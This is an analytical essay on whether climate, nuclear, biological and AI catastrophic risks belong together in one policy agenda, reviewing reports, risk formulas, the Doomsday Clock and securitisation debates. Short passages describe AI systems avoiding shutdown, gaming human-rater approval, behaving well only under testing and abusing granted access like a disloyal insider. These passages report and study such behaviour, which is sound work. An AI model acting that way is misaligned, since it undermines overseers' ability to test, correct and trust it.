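The 300 participants far outnumbered the two dozen people who met in Virginia in 2017 to discuss climate and nuclear risks, but their views don't amount to 300 independent judgements, because the organisers sent out background papers before the meetings. The Future of Life Institute's head of AI and national security wrote one of the three papers for the cyber roundtable, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2026). He also wrote the opening paper on how to frame the risks for the biology roundtable, whose results appeared in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). Participants had therefore already been given one partner's idea of convergence when they arrived. They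 were free to reject it, and the published analysis devotes considerable space to people who doubt that AI is so important.

### Three views of AI's future

In the opening chapter of *Converging Risks*, the Federation of American Scientists sorts opinion about AI into three camps, which differ in how capable they expect AI to become and who they think is acting.

The "mirage" camp sees people as the only actors. It argues that investors, companies and officials have credited a limited technology with extraordinary powers, as they did with cryptocurrencies and in earlier AI booms. The dangers it sees are fraud, wasted money, and organisations installing systems that don't yet work.

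The "normal technology" camp compares AI with steam power or electricity. In this view, AI could transform society, but over decades, because factories, armies and ministries have to reorganise before they benefit much from it. The camp sees the person or institution using AI as the important actor. It worries that people will trust unreliable systems too much, and that less skilled attackers will gain abilities that only experts had before.

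The "autonomous power" camp believes that an AI system may itself become an actor. Its members point to rapid progress in software engineering, which could lead to AI that improves AI. They also argue that a system pursuing almost any ambitious goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. They find comparisons with electricity useless and prefer comparisons with biological evolution or pandemics. They think the change could come within years and that the worst outcome is human extinction.

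*Converging Risks* works mainly with the second and third views, on the grounds that questions of global risk are "most visible" from them. This reasoning is rather circular, since any danger is most visible to the people who believe in it. AI's progress since May has made the choice easier to defend. But the federation could have made the stronger argument that the mirage view also supports a link between AI and weapons. If a military command believes the advertising and puts an unreliable system into its early-warning network, it creates a real danger even though the system lacks the promised intelligence.

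The claim that AI makes weapons risks worse means different things under the other two views. In the normal technology view, AI is a "capability multiplier" that improves existing means of coercion and mostly doesn't create new forms of violence. The Federation of American Scientists made a stronger claim when promoting the project, saying that AI "has supercharged the threat of nuclear weapons", which goes well beyond what its own analysis supports. In the autonomous power view, misuse by people is the smaller problem, and an AI system that escaped control might itself use cyber attacks or other weapons.

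### The risk formula and its limits

The Federation of American Scientists analyses these dangers with a formula that US security agencies commonly use:

**risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence**

Threat covers the actors who might do harm and their intentions and capabilities. Vulnerability is any weakness that lets them succeed, in equipment, institutions or the people supervising a machine. Consequence is the harm that follows. The federation's first example is polio. Vaccination made fewer people susceptible and made it harder for the virus to spread, so the risk fell greatly even though the virus still exists. During the Cold War, hotlines made governments less vulnerable to misreading each other, and arms treaties limited how destructive a war could be.

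The federation thinks AI may raise all three factors at once, by strengthening attackers, adding complexity that hides weaknesses, and leaving less time to contain a failure. Because the formula multiplies these factors, modest increases in each compound. If, for illustration, AI raised each factor by 20 per cent, risk would rise by about 73 per cent (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.728). Reductions compound too, so a government could cancel that increase by cutting all three factors by about 17 per cent each, whereas cutting only one would require a 42 per cent reduction.

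The 73 per cent depends on how finely the analyst divides up the risk, so it would be a mistake to take it seriously as an estimate. The federation also splits threat into intent × capability. If AI raised each of those by 20 per cent, along with vulnerability and consequence, the four increases together would slightly more than double the risk. The factors would probably not all rise together, either. A chatbot may make a terrorist group more capable without making it more hostile. The federation offers no figures of its own and calls the formula "a heuristic, and not a literal equation".

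The formula is more exact if threat means the chance that somebody attempts an attack, vulnerability the chance that the attempt succeeds, and consequence the average harm if it does. The product is then the expected harm. But multiplying separately estimated averages can give the wrong result, because the factors tend to rise and fall together. Suppose a country spends half its time in calm, with a 10 per cent chance of an attempt and a 10 per cent chance that it would succeed, and half in crisis, when the chances are 30 and 50 per cent. The averages are 20 and 30 per cent, which multiply to 6 per cent. The real chance of a successful attack is the average of 1 per cent in calm and 15 per cent in crisis, or 8 per cent. Multiplying the averages misses a quarter of that chance because attempts are more likely when defences are weaker. If AI helps attackers find weak points, the error grows.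 The federation knows about this problem and cites a 2008 paper by Louis Anthony Cox on the formula's limitations for terrorism.

The formula also fits accidents badly. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist. The danger came from the warning system and from how frightened officers might respond to it. Many of the nuclear dangers that the federation describes are similar. Two governments misread each other's machines, or each believes it has no time to check. An analyst can enter the adversary as the "threat", but a single multiplication cannot represent how each side reacts to the other, which matters most.

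Loss of control is the hardest case. The federation describes three weaknesses that could lead to it. First, developers train a system on something they can measure, such as the approval of human raters, and it may learn to win approval without doing what they wanted. Second, it may learn to recognise tests and behave well only during them. Third, its owners give it tools, passwords and permissions to make it useful, so a system with harmful aims would be inside trusted networks, much like a disloyal employee.

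A weakness normally lets in an existing enemy, but here it creates one, which is why the federation says that threat and vulnerability can blur together. An analyst who listed hostile actors before the system went into use would find none, enter something close to zero for threat, and get a risk close to zero however poor the oversight was. Used mechanically, the formula therefore gives its lowest risk estimates in the case that the autonomous power camp fears most.

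The federation's formula could be fixed by letting threat depend on vulnerability. If the two are proportional, risk varies with the square of vulnerability, so halving the weaknesses in oversight cuts the risk to a quarter instead of a half. Proportionality is only an assumption, because nobody has measured the relationship. But threat does seem to rise with vulnerability, since good oversight makes a hostile system less likely to arise and also limits what it could do. The federation doesn't make this change, but it reaches a compatible conclusion, that testing, monitoring and shutdown procedures belong among a country's security defences.

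### Why climate change is missing

None of the six roundtables was about climate change, and *Converging Risks* doesn't discuss it or explain why it was left out. The paper comes closest in two passing remarks, one listing "environmental cost" among the everyday problems that the mirage camp thinks officials neglect, and one suggesting AI's energy use as a measure of how fast the industry is growing. None of the roughly 60 participants who agreed to be named represented an organisation that works mainly on climate. They came from places such as RAND, the Carnegie Endowment, AI policy groups and biosecurity centres. The Future of Life Institute's account of convergence and NTI's nuclear project don't mention climate change either.

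This silence doesn't mean that they think climate change is harmless. The Future of Life Institute and the Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, urged governments in a public letter to act on the dangers of the climate crisis, pandemics, nuclear weapons and ungoverned AI. But the institute doesn't say that AI makes climate change worse.

The most likely explanation is the way organisations divide their work. Chaudhry and Klein (2024), in *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, describe the Future of Life Institute as working on large-scale risks "with a particular focus on artificial intelligence". The federation's Global Risk Program names nuclear war, pandemics, biological attack and collisions with near-Earth objects as its key areas. Asteroids have even less to do with AI than droughts do, so the program can't have chosen these areas for their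 connection with AI. The AI project probably took its subjects from specialists the two partners already knew.

A better defence of the omission would be that AI amplifies things people can misuse, and nobody uses the climate as a weapon. That would be a sensible way to limit a project, but it doesn't follow from the federation's own formula. The federation counts polio as a threat even though it has no intent behind it, so a heatwave could count too. The federation also warns that cyber attacks or physical damage could cut off the steady electricity and good communications that military AI needs. Extreme weather would be an obvious addition to that warning. The effect might be small, but none of the three organisations has argued that it is.

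### How the two agendas differ

An AI-centred agenda holds that AI makes biological, nuclear and cyber dangers worse, but it does not claim that a pandemic makes nuclear war more likely, or the reverse. The main exception is cyber, because an attack on a power grid could also disrupt hospitals, banks and armed forces. The climate agenda of the Council on Strategic Risks and BASIC puts more emphasis on how each danger worsens the other.

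The two agendas also focus on different places and people. The 2017 working group ranked regions, while the AI-centred organisations rank capabilities. They examine what a model can do, who has access to it and which institutions rely on it, so they concentrate on a handful of companies and the American and Chinese armed forces. A country such as Bangladesh, one of the working group's first examples, hardly matters on this agenda. Officials who want to influence frontier AI can begin with a few developers, whereas greenhouse gases come from almost every economy.

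Climate specialists can plan decades ahead, but nobody can forecast AI that far. The federation describes an "evidence dilemma", a term from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, in which AI changes faster than researchers can study its effects. Officials may choose the wrong measure if they act early, but if they wait, a dangerous ability may already have spread.

The evidence that AI raises the risk of nuclear war is not much stronger than the evidence that climate change does. The AI-centred view has a shorter chain of causes, and researchers can test some of the links, especially in biology and cyber security. But the federation concedes that there are few if any real cases of AI supporting decisions in a nuclear crisis, so it relies on simulations, war games and comparisons with older technology. The two views are compatible. In the terms of polycrisis theory, warming could be a slow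 stress on India and Pakistan, while AI could shorten the time their leaders have to think after a sudden trigger. Neither camp has yet worked out how these effects would combine.

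## The view that catastrophes belong on one list, linked or not

The climate and AI agendas both depend on showing that one danger makes another worse. Some researchers and officials make a weaker claim, that governments should assess all the largest dangers side by side because of the harm each could do. This could be right even if none of the dangers affected the others. Warming doesn't make an asteroid strike more likely, but a government that wants to prevent hundreds of millions of deaths has the same reason to study both.

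The usual argument multiplies the chance of an event by the harm it would do. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a billion people has an expected toll of a million, so on this view it deserves about as much concern as a disaster certain to kill a million. Some philosophers also count everyone who might live in the future, which makes human extinction outweigh almost anything else. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a RAND Corporation study for the US government, sets out this reasoning and the main objections to it, including the political scientist Joseph Nye's objection to a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one". But a common list doesn't depend on counting future people, because a large nuclear war would kill enough people alive today to belong on it.

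A better reason for grouping unconnected dangers, such as nuclear war and supervolcanoes, is that people may neglect them for the same reasons. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, summarise an argument by the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, who calls this neglect the "Tragedy of the Uncommons". People worry less about disasters they have never experienced, and the details of one death can move them more than the loss of millions. The law is also a weak deterrent, presumably because a large enough catastrophe could leave no court to punish anyone.

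### The 2022 Act

Most government agencies handle particular hazards, so somebody has to order an assessment that covers them all. Congress did so in December 2022, when it passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of a large defence bill. *Senate Report 117-254*, which explains the original bill, justified it on the grounds that the threats were severe enough to seriously harm or destroy civilisation, or cause human extinction.

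According to the U.S. Code, the Act's examples are nuclear war, severe pandemics, abrupt climate change, supervolcanoes, collisions with asteroids or comets, and accidents or deliberate harm involving emerging technologies. Any threat can qualify if it could wreck critical infrastructure or significantly harm civilisation, even if it is unrelated to the others. Congress told the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate the work with a wide group of officials, including the national security adviser, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Geological Survey and NASA.

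The first report was due within a year, and later ones every ten years. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, says the department released the first in late October 2024, which would make it about ten months late. A ten-year cycle is fine for volcanoes but far too slow for AI, because officials who relied on the 2024 assessment until the next one was due would be using a long-outdated description of the technology.

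### The RAND assessment

The department gave the job to a research centre that RAND runs for it. Willis and colleagues covered six hazards, with AI as the emerging technology and synthetic biology included under pandemics. They reviewed unclassified research and did not build new models. Each hazard had its own small team, and nobody served on two of these teams. Another group wrote the chapters comparing the hazards.

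Willis and colleagues judged consequences in four categories: deaths, damage to ecosystems, disruption of economies and governments, and loss of human capability (people's health, ties to others and control over their surroundings). They measured deaths only roughly, in steps from "millions or fewer" to "billions or more". They judged the other three by how intense the damage would be, how far it would spread and how long it would last. A disaster that killed relatively few people could therefore still count as a catastrophe if it brought down governments.

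They were much more reluctant to put numbers on likelihood. The evidence for several of the hazards is thin, and they thought expert estimates would not help much with very new or poorly understood dangers. The six hazards also arise from such different processes that comparing them mainly by probability would, in their words, "submerge more information than it would reveal".

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Outlook for the next decade |
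|---|---|---|---|
| Supervolcanoes | One supereruption about every 15,000 years | Clear that they happen; weaker on timing and global effects | Constant |
| Asteroids and comets | About every 100 years for an object 30 metres across, every 100,000 years for 300 metres and every 10 million years for 3 kilometres | Geological record and observations of the sky | Constant or falling |
| Climate change | 2°C of warming likely; less than a 1 per cent chance of more than 4°C | Good on near-term temperatures, poor on tipping points | Rising |
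| Pandemics | No figure | Strong that natural pandemics will increase; little on laboratory accidents or engineered diseases | Rising |
| Nuclear war | Other researchers' estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80 per cent | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Rising |
| AI | No figure | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Rising, but with great uncertainty |

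Over the next 30 years, the period Congress asked about, the rates in the table imply a chance of about 0.2 per cent for a supereruption and about 0.03 per cent for a 300-metre asteroid hitting the Earth. No similar calculation is possible for nuclear war, because the published estimates differ so much and leaders can change the danger within days. The most exact figures are for the hazards that depend least on human decisions. The quality of the figures is therefore a poor guide to what governments should worry about, since ranking the hazards that way would put volcanoes near the top and AI at the bottom.

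Although Willis and colleagues declined to put the hazards on a single scale, they conclude that global catastrophic risk as a whole has been rising and will probably continue to rise. This conclusion hardly needs a single scale. If the dangers from nuclear war, climate change and pandemics are growing, the danger from volcanoes is constant and only the danger from asteroids may be shrinking, the total rises under almost any weighting, unless AI becomes much safer. The claim about pandemics is the weakest, because vaccines, treatment and detection are improving at the same time as the ability to make dangerous pathogens. Willis and colleagues are not quite consistent about AI. They list the risk as increasing in one table but write elsewhere that the uncertainties make any change difficult to determine with confidence.

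They discuss how the hazards could interact, including through links that would be familiar to people working on climate change and on AI. A severe pandemic could raise the risk of war, and a society that had just been through either might be unable to deflect an asteroid. A very large impact could set off a supervolcano. Warming moves people and animals into new areas, which helps diseases spread. AI could help someone cause a pandemic, and conflicts could escalate if militaries relied on it too heavily. An AI system with aims its makers did not intend might consume so many resources that it worsened climate change. AI might also help address almost every hazard on the list, for example by speeding up vaccine development or improving the search for asteroids.

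This discussion is about a page long and gives no probabilities, so it is closer to a set of possibilities than to a finding. Its example for warming is disease rather than war, so it lends little support to the Council on Strategic Risks' central claim about nuclear danger.

The assessments of individual hazards also concentrate on direct effects. This keeps the work manageable, but it will make climate change look less dangerous than it is if the Council is right that warming does much of its harm by weakening governments and aggravating conflicts. In Toby Ord's terms, the method is better suited to dangers that could themselves be catastrophes than to risk factors. So a list presented as neutral about links can still favour dangers that do their damage directly.

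### The Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock, the best-known attempt to consider several catastrophes together, is much older than the Act. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* introduced it in 1947, when its concern was a nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union. Midnight on the Clock stands for catastrophe. According to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026), its Science and Security Board sets the Clock every year after consulting a board of sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates. The setting is a judgement, not the result of a formula. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) explains that the hands move forward or back depending on whether people have acted against the threats. The setting therefore partly reflects how governments behave.

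The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists says the board first considered climate change in 2007, the same year that the retired officers at CNA called it a threat multiplier. AI has no clear starting date because the Bulletin groups it with biotechnology and others under "disruptive technologies".

On 27 January 2026 the board moved the Clock from 89 seconds to 85, the closest it has ever been to midnight. It pointed to three conflicts in 2025 that involved nuclear powers: Russia's war in Ukraine, the fighting between India and Pakistan in May, and the Israeli and American attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities in June. New START, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads, was about to expire. On climate, the board cited record levels of carbon dioxide and the Trump administration's hostility to renewable energy. It also worried about "mirror life", synthetic organisms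 built from mirror images of natural molecules, which might escape the controls that keep ordinary microbes in check. It was concerned that the American, Russian and Chinese armed forces were adopting AI, and that AI could help people design new pathogens and flood public debate with falsehoods.

The board ties these dangers together mainly through politics. It blames a "failure of leadership" for the new setting and calls nationalistic autocracy a "threat accelerant", because aggressive governments are less willing to cooperate on anything. Polycrisis researchers would call this a common stress rather than a domino effect. The board's four requests to governments suggest it sees closer ties between AI and weapons than between either and the climate. It asks for action on AI together with biological threats and for talks on AI in nuclear command and control, but makes a separate request on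 fossil fuels.

The obvious objection is that a single figure can't combine such different dangers. A nuclear war could begin and end in an afternoon, while the climate changes over decades, so it isn't clear what a number of seconds measures for each. The Clock also has no published weights. If the nuclear danger fell while the biological danger grew, the hands might not move, and anyone who saw only the setting would learn nothing about either change. Since 2017 the board has made smaller moves, from half a minute that year to one second in 2025, which imply more precision than any expert on nuclear war or AI has. Willis and colleagues' case against comparing hazards mainly by probability applies even more strongly here, although they were explaining their own method, not criticising the Clock.

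This confusion occurs in practice. The Stimson Center's *Top 10 Global Risks* for 2026, written before the Clock's January change, opens its entry on nuclear weapons with the earlier setting of 89 seconds. That setting also reflected climate change, biology and AI, so it was poor evidence about nuclear weapons in particular.

The Bulletin replies, in effect, that the Clock isn't meant as a measurement, describing it as "a metaphor, a reminder of the perils we must address". This partly answers the objection, since a metaphor doesn't need units, and the long statement published with each setting discusses the dangers one by one. But the Bulletin also calls the Clock a "universally recognized indicator of the world's vulnerability to global catastrophe", and an indicator needs some relation to what it indicates. The Clock is probably most useful for getting people to read the statement. The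 number itself adds no evidence, beyond the reasons the board gives, that the world became more dangerous between one January and the next.

### Two lists for 2026

The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) names five dangers: catastrophic climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making and near-Earth asteroids. The Swedish foundation, started in 2012 by the financial analyst László Szombatfalvy, has different specialists write about each danger and does not rank them. Yet the report's foreword calls the risks "deeply interconnected", so the foundation is only partly an example of the view that links don't matter. Asteroids fit the word "interconnected" badly, and the foreword's examples of risks that governments should not handle separately are all man-made.

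The asteroid chapter, however, provides the best argument for a common list. In January 2025 astronomers calculated that asteroid 2024 YR4, about 60 metres across, had a 1.3 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. This exceeded an agreed threshold of 1 per cent, so the United Nations formally notified all its member states, and a group of 20 space agencies began to follow the case. The estimate peaked at 3.1 per cent before new observations brought it down to 0.004 per cent in late February. The foundation contrasts this with the possible collapse of the Atlantic ocean circulation that carries heat northwards. It considers that risk far higher, but no agreed threshold or warning system exists for it.

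This comparison is useful even without a causal link between asteroids and ocean currents. It shows that governments can agree in advance how to respond to a small chance of disaster, and it raises the question of why they have done so for one danger and not for another. Part of the answer is that astronomers can calculate an orbit far more reliably than climate scientists can predict a tipping point. But the difference in treatment looks even stranger given that an asteroid of that size would devastate a region rather than the world.

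The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, has a very different idea of a global risk. Its forecasters, who once worked at the US National Intelligence Council, have made annual predictions since 2017, looking only one year ahead. Most of their ten risks for 2026 are political or economic: an American financial crisis, the dissolution of the international order, Washington's turn towards Latin America, protests by young people, an emboldened Russia, and conflict in the Middle East and Asia. Climate change, nuclear weapons and AI each have an entry. The forecasters rate the probability of every risk, which is easier for events in the coming year than for the end of civilisation.

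The Stimson Center's entry on AI is mostly about lost jobs and a possible financial bubble. The Center suggests that "the real problem" may be that AI delivers much less than its promoters promised, and it mentions human extinction only in the last sentence. AI's progress during 2026 has made the technical part of that doubt look badly out of date, though investors can still lose money on a technology that works. The Center also mentions some causal links in passing. It lists water disputes among the things that could restart fighting between India and Pakistan, and says a five-year drought has added to Iran's troubles, but it puts neither under climate change.

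| List | What puts a danger on it | Dangers besides climate change, nuclear weapons and AI | What AI mainly means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willis and colleagues, under the Act | Harm on a global scale | Pandemics, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes | Worsening other catastrophes, destabilising societies and taking power away from people |
| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists | People created it and could control it | Biological threats | Military use, disinformation and new pathogens |
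| Global Challenges Foundation | Threat to human life worldwide | Ecological collapse, asteroids, other weapons of mass destruction | Military decisions |
| Stimson Center | Danger to the world in the coming year | War, financial crisis, protest and the decline of international institutions | Lost jobs and a financial bubble |

Climate change, nuclear weapons and AI are the only dangers that appear on all four lists. The lists agree less than this suggests, because they use "AI" for quite different problems. The market crash on the Stimson Center's list would not qualify as a global catastrophe under the Act, and the foundation has no separate entry for pandemics, although both the Act and the Bulletin treat biological danger as a leading concern. The choice of risks also depends heavily on the time horizon and the question asked. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026),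 for example, 18 per cent of the people surveyed chose economic confrontation between states as the top risk for 2026, and 14 per cent chose armed conflict between states. Those percentages measure opinion about which risk is greatest, not how likely each risk is.

### Is there one field behind the list?

If the largest catastrophes form a natural group, one would expect researchers to study them together. Jehn and colleagues looked for such a field in July 2024 by searching OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for documents that used the phrase "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". They found 3,437. They counted two documents as similar when both cited the same works, and used a computer program to sort the documents into clusters. After they removed weakly connected documents and clusters on other subjects, including some that used "existential risk" in connection with illness,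 1,105 documents remained.

These fell into ten clusters. Four are about particular dangers or technologies: AI, climate change, pandemics and emerging biotechnologies. The others cover the field's founding texts, governance, risk management, reasoning about risk, food security and resilience, and transhumanism, a movement to extend human abilities through technology. Output grew from about ten documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. AI received the most attention, followed closely by climate change.

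Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, which is surprising because it was the danger that first made people think seriously about destroying civilisation. The most likely explanation is that the search missed nuclear strategists who never use the phrase "global catastrophic risk". That term became established only in 2008, whereas specialists have studied nuclear war since the 1940s under headings such as deterrence and arms control. The result suggests that many nuclear specialists don't think of themselves as working on one item of a longer list, but it doesn't show that scholars neglect nuclear war.

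Jehn and colleagues note that many of the field's early scholars were especially interested in advanced AI, so AI's prominence in the literature partly reflects who founded the field. It isn't a measure of how dangerous AI is compared with other risks. Climate change has a large cluster of documents, but only two of them explored what an existential risk from climate change would be. Many of the others use the term while discussing something else.

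There is some evidence for a single field. All ten clusters share at least a few references, and a handful of organisations, mostly American and British, employ many of the most prolific authors. In 2020 papers on pandemics increased while the other clusters shrank or stayed the same size, perhaps because researchers switched subjects when COVID-19 arrived. If they did, their methods presumably apply to more than one danger.

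But some of the overlaps are very small, and no journal serves the whole field. *Futures*, one of the most common outlets, publishes work from the founding cluster, while *AI & Society* publishes papers on AI and on reasoning about risk. The clusters may share references mainly because authors cite the same definitions before turning to their own subjects. Jehn and colleagues recommend new conferences and perhaps new journals to bring the clusters together. Several of them work at the organisations they identify as central to the field, so they have some interest in its growth, but in making this recommendation they also concede that the field is not yet very unified.

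The evidence fits a small field that studies large catastrophes in general, alongside much bigger fields that each study one danger and whose researchers occasionally borrow the general field's vocabulary. RAND divided its work in much the same way. A common list can still be justified, since a finance ministry can compare spending on schools and hospitals without a single science of both. But whoever draws up the list has to rely on specialists who rarely compare their estimates.

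Food security research comes closest to addressing the list as a whole. A supereruption, a large asteroid impact and a nuclear war could each block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world, so a plan for feeding people without normal crops would be useful after any of them. This kind of shared preparation helps much less with AI. When Willis and colleagues listed ways to respond to each hazard and recover from it, they wrote "not applicable" for AI, because nobody knows well enough what an AI catastrophe would look like.

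## The case for keeping the risks apart

People think that climate change, strategic weapons and AI are better left to separate specialists for different reasons. Some want to protect environmental policy from military influence, while others want to stop environmental policy from interfering with the armed forces. An answer that satisfies one group may therefore be irrelevant to another.

### Environmental harm and organised violence

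Daniel Deudney, an American political scientist, made the classic argument in 1990, as the Cold War was ending. Several writers, notably Jessica Tuchman Mathews, had proposed redefining national security to include the environment. Deudney replied in the journal *Millennium* with "The Case Against Linking Environmental Degradation and National Security", and published a shorter version in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* the next year. He took environmental damage seriously, but thought it had so little in common with organised violence, the traditional concern of security institutions, that those institutions would handle it badly.

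Disease, old age and accidents kill people, but nobody calls them threats to national security. Deudney argued that the term would stop being useful if it covered everything that makes people worse off. Environmental damage also has different causes from war. An invading army comes from another country, whereas polluters and their victims often live in the same one, and pollution that does spread is not confined by borders. Governments plan wars, but environmental damage is almost always a side effect of farming, building and manufacturing.

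The remedies differ too. Armies are secretive and hierarchical, rely on expensive specialised equipment, and train people to kill and destroy. Environmental repair depends on millions of civilians changing how they build houses, grow food and dispose of waste.

Environmentalists who used the language of security mostly wanted to convey urgency. Deudney warned that this language would also bring nationalism. National feeling depends on a foreign enemy, but in environmental matters "we" are the enemy. Americans might resent deforestation in Brazil more than the clearing of their own forests, which would make treaties harder to agree and, in the extreme case, could be an excuse for intervention. He also doubted that people could stay alarmed for long enough. The energy crisis of the 1970s had produced an expensive synthetic fuels programme and complicated price controls, but few lasting changes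 in behaviour.

*A Greening of National Security?*, in The Wilson Quarterly, summarises a related argument by the political scientist Marc Levy. He accepted that ozone depletion and catastrophic warming could endanger the United States, but thought that calling them security threats would change neither the analysis nor the remedy. The American response to ozone depletion in the late 1980s worked well, and he suggested this may have been because officials treated it as a problem of public health and hazardous chemicals.

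Deudney also questioned whether environmental decline would cause wars. Countries can buy most resources more cheaply than they can conquer them, and industry can often replace a scarce material with a common one. He thought rivers that cross borders were more a reason for peace, because dams are expensive and easy to destroy, so each side can threaten the other's. Very poor countries also make weak aggressors, and he quoted the nuclear strategist Bernard Brodie's view that "the predisposing factors to military aggression are full bellies, not empty ones."

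CNAS's *Reading Old Magazines* (2009) reviewed the debate nearly twenty years later and sided with Mathews. It disputed the claim about substitutes, because military electronics depend on materials such as indium that manufacturers can't easily replace. It also questioned why governments should forever define security as protection from organised violence. Finally, it argued that Mathews had won because Congress and the Pentagon had by then written the environment into their plans. This was weak even in 2009, since official adoption doesn't make an idea correct, and by the same test Deudney has been winning since 2025.

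A better reply is that Deudney's four differences address a claim that most climate security specialists no longer make. He showed that environmental damage is not a kind of violence, but it could still cause violence. Economic depressions have no intentions or armies either, and Deudney granted that past ones seem to have contributed to international conflict. He doubted that environmental decline would work in the same way, but his only evidence against a causal link is about resource wars, and part of it has become less convincing. He expected a ruined country to lose its ability to wage war. That is plausible for an invasion, but a country that already has nuclear warheads doesn't need a healthy economy to fire them. Pakistan, now the leading example in arguments about climate and nuclear risk, did not test a nuclear weapon until 1998.

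Deudney's point about remedies has held up better, because a causal link to war would not by itself make drought a job for a defence ministry. Most climate security work is consistent with this point. CNA's retired officers, for example, asked the armed forces to plan for climate change and left cutting emissions mainly to civilians. Deudney's criteria would be harder to reconcile with the AI agenda. A biological attack planned with AI's help would count as a security threat, but an AI accident would not, so different institutions would handle two dangers that can come from the same system.

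### What a threat label permits

Deudney feared that armies would bring the wrong habits to environmental problems. Securitisation theory addresses a more general danger, that people will accept measures they would otherwise refuse once something is called a threat. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the fullest account of it in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They argue that calling something a security issue can itself change what a government may do. Someone with authority declares that a danger threatens the survival of something people value, such as the state or the nation. The attempt succeeds only if the audience accepts this claim. Leaders can then break rules that normally bind them, by acting in secret, suspending rights or skipping debate.

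This account applies whether or not the danger is real, since a government can securitise an imaginary threat or deal with a real one through ordinary laws and budgets. Buzan and his colleagues generally preferred ordinary measures, and saw a turn to emergency measures as a sign that normal politics had failed.

The decision to use nuclear weapons shows how far the process can go, since hardly any other public decision of comparable importance is so far removed from public debate. An American president can order a launch without anyone else's agreement. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) reports that most Americans are uncomfortable with this, and that some members of Congress have introduced legislation to limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons first.

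Critics fear a milder version of this for climate change. *Climatizing National Security*, an article in a Chicago law journal, says they worry about more government secrecy, fewer civil liberties and worse treatment of disadvantaged groups. The Breakthrough Institute's *The Guns of Warming*, by a writer who once played a small part in promoting the security argument, says the argument did little for the climate and mostly helped to justify military spending. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Green Wars* complains that American officials began treating environmental damage as a security threat without most of the public noticing.

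The worry is most concrete for migration. *The Climate Threat*, Alice Hill's essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, includes pressure on American borders among the dangers of a warming world. Hill uses this to argue for preparation, but a government could accept the same forecast and build a bigger wall instead. Miskinis (2025), in *National Security Impact of Climate Change Opportunism*, suggests that something like this is already happening, and calls the Trump administration's deployment of soldiers and armoured vehicles at the border a "not irrational" response to climate change.

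However, that example does not fit the theory very well. The administration never presents migration as a climate problem, so it has not securitised the climate. It removed climate change from its list of threats and still militarised the border. Keeping the two subjects apart evidently did not prevent the outcome that critics of securitisation fear.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a similar argument about AI without using the theory. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they give three marks of an "extraordinary" measure. It acts on harms that have been predicted but not yet demonstrated. It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse. It bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through an emergency declaration. A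 measure needn't have all three, but the more it has, the better the justification should be.

Kapoor and Narayanan point out that American officials have overreached before. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions on the internet, although Congress passed something much narrower. The government also restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later rolled back these controls, and online banking now depends on encryption. Kapoor and Narayanan expect limits on AI to escalate in the same way, because each new model would seem to justify slightly more control than the last. They ask supporters of such limits to say where they would stop.

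One reply to these concerns is that politicians and military officers have described climate change as a security threat for decades, and few exceptional measures have followed. Boulton (2022), in *PLAN E*, cites a review by Lisa Dellmuth and colleagues that found little evidence of coherent securitisation across international organisations. Scholars disagree about whether the attempt to securitise climate change failed or whether climate change became one more consideration in defence, migration and development policy. This record should reassure people who worry about emergency powers and disappoint those who hoped that the word "security" would produce emergency action on emissions. However, the review covered international bodies and not national governments, which control most armed forces.

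Boulton goes further, arguing that leaving climate change out of mainstream security strategy is now the riskier choice. Before using threat language, she studied its dangers and concluded that they were greatest when people attached the threat to a particular group. Her plan therefore targets harmful actions and avoids naming enemies. That seems a good rule, but politicians will be tempted to break it because arriving migrants are more visible to voters than carbon dioxide.

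The theory also doesn't help in deciding when exceptional measures are right. The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom Kapoor and Narayanan were replying, thinks AI may justify them because its new abilities surprise even its developers. Kapoor and Narayanan's first mark, which concerns demonstrated harm, is weak here. Waiting for such harm makes sense when it is small or reversible, but not when it is a catastrophe that might happen only once. Still, their scale is more useful than a general suspicion of the word "security". A survey of which naval bases are likely to flood has none of the three marks, while a ban on publishing AI research would have at least two. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves place voluntary testing of AI models before release near the mild end.

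### The specialists and the nuclear analogy

Many specialists make the more practical objection that the risks involve such different actors, timescales, evidence and tools that somebody who tries to cover all of them will understand none of them well.

| Risk | Who causes it | How quickly harm can arrive | Best evidence | Main tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Almost every economy, without intending to | Decades, with sudden disasters along the way | Temperature records and physical models | Cutting emissions; adapting to heat, flood and drought |
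| Nuclear weapons | Nine governments | Minutes to hours | Two wartime attacks, weapons tests and false alarms | Deterrence, treaties, inspections, control of uranium and plutonium |
| Biological weapons | Governments and perhaps small groups | Days to months | Natural epidemics and a few past attacks | A treaty ban without routine inspections, screening of DNA orders, vaccines |
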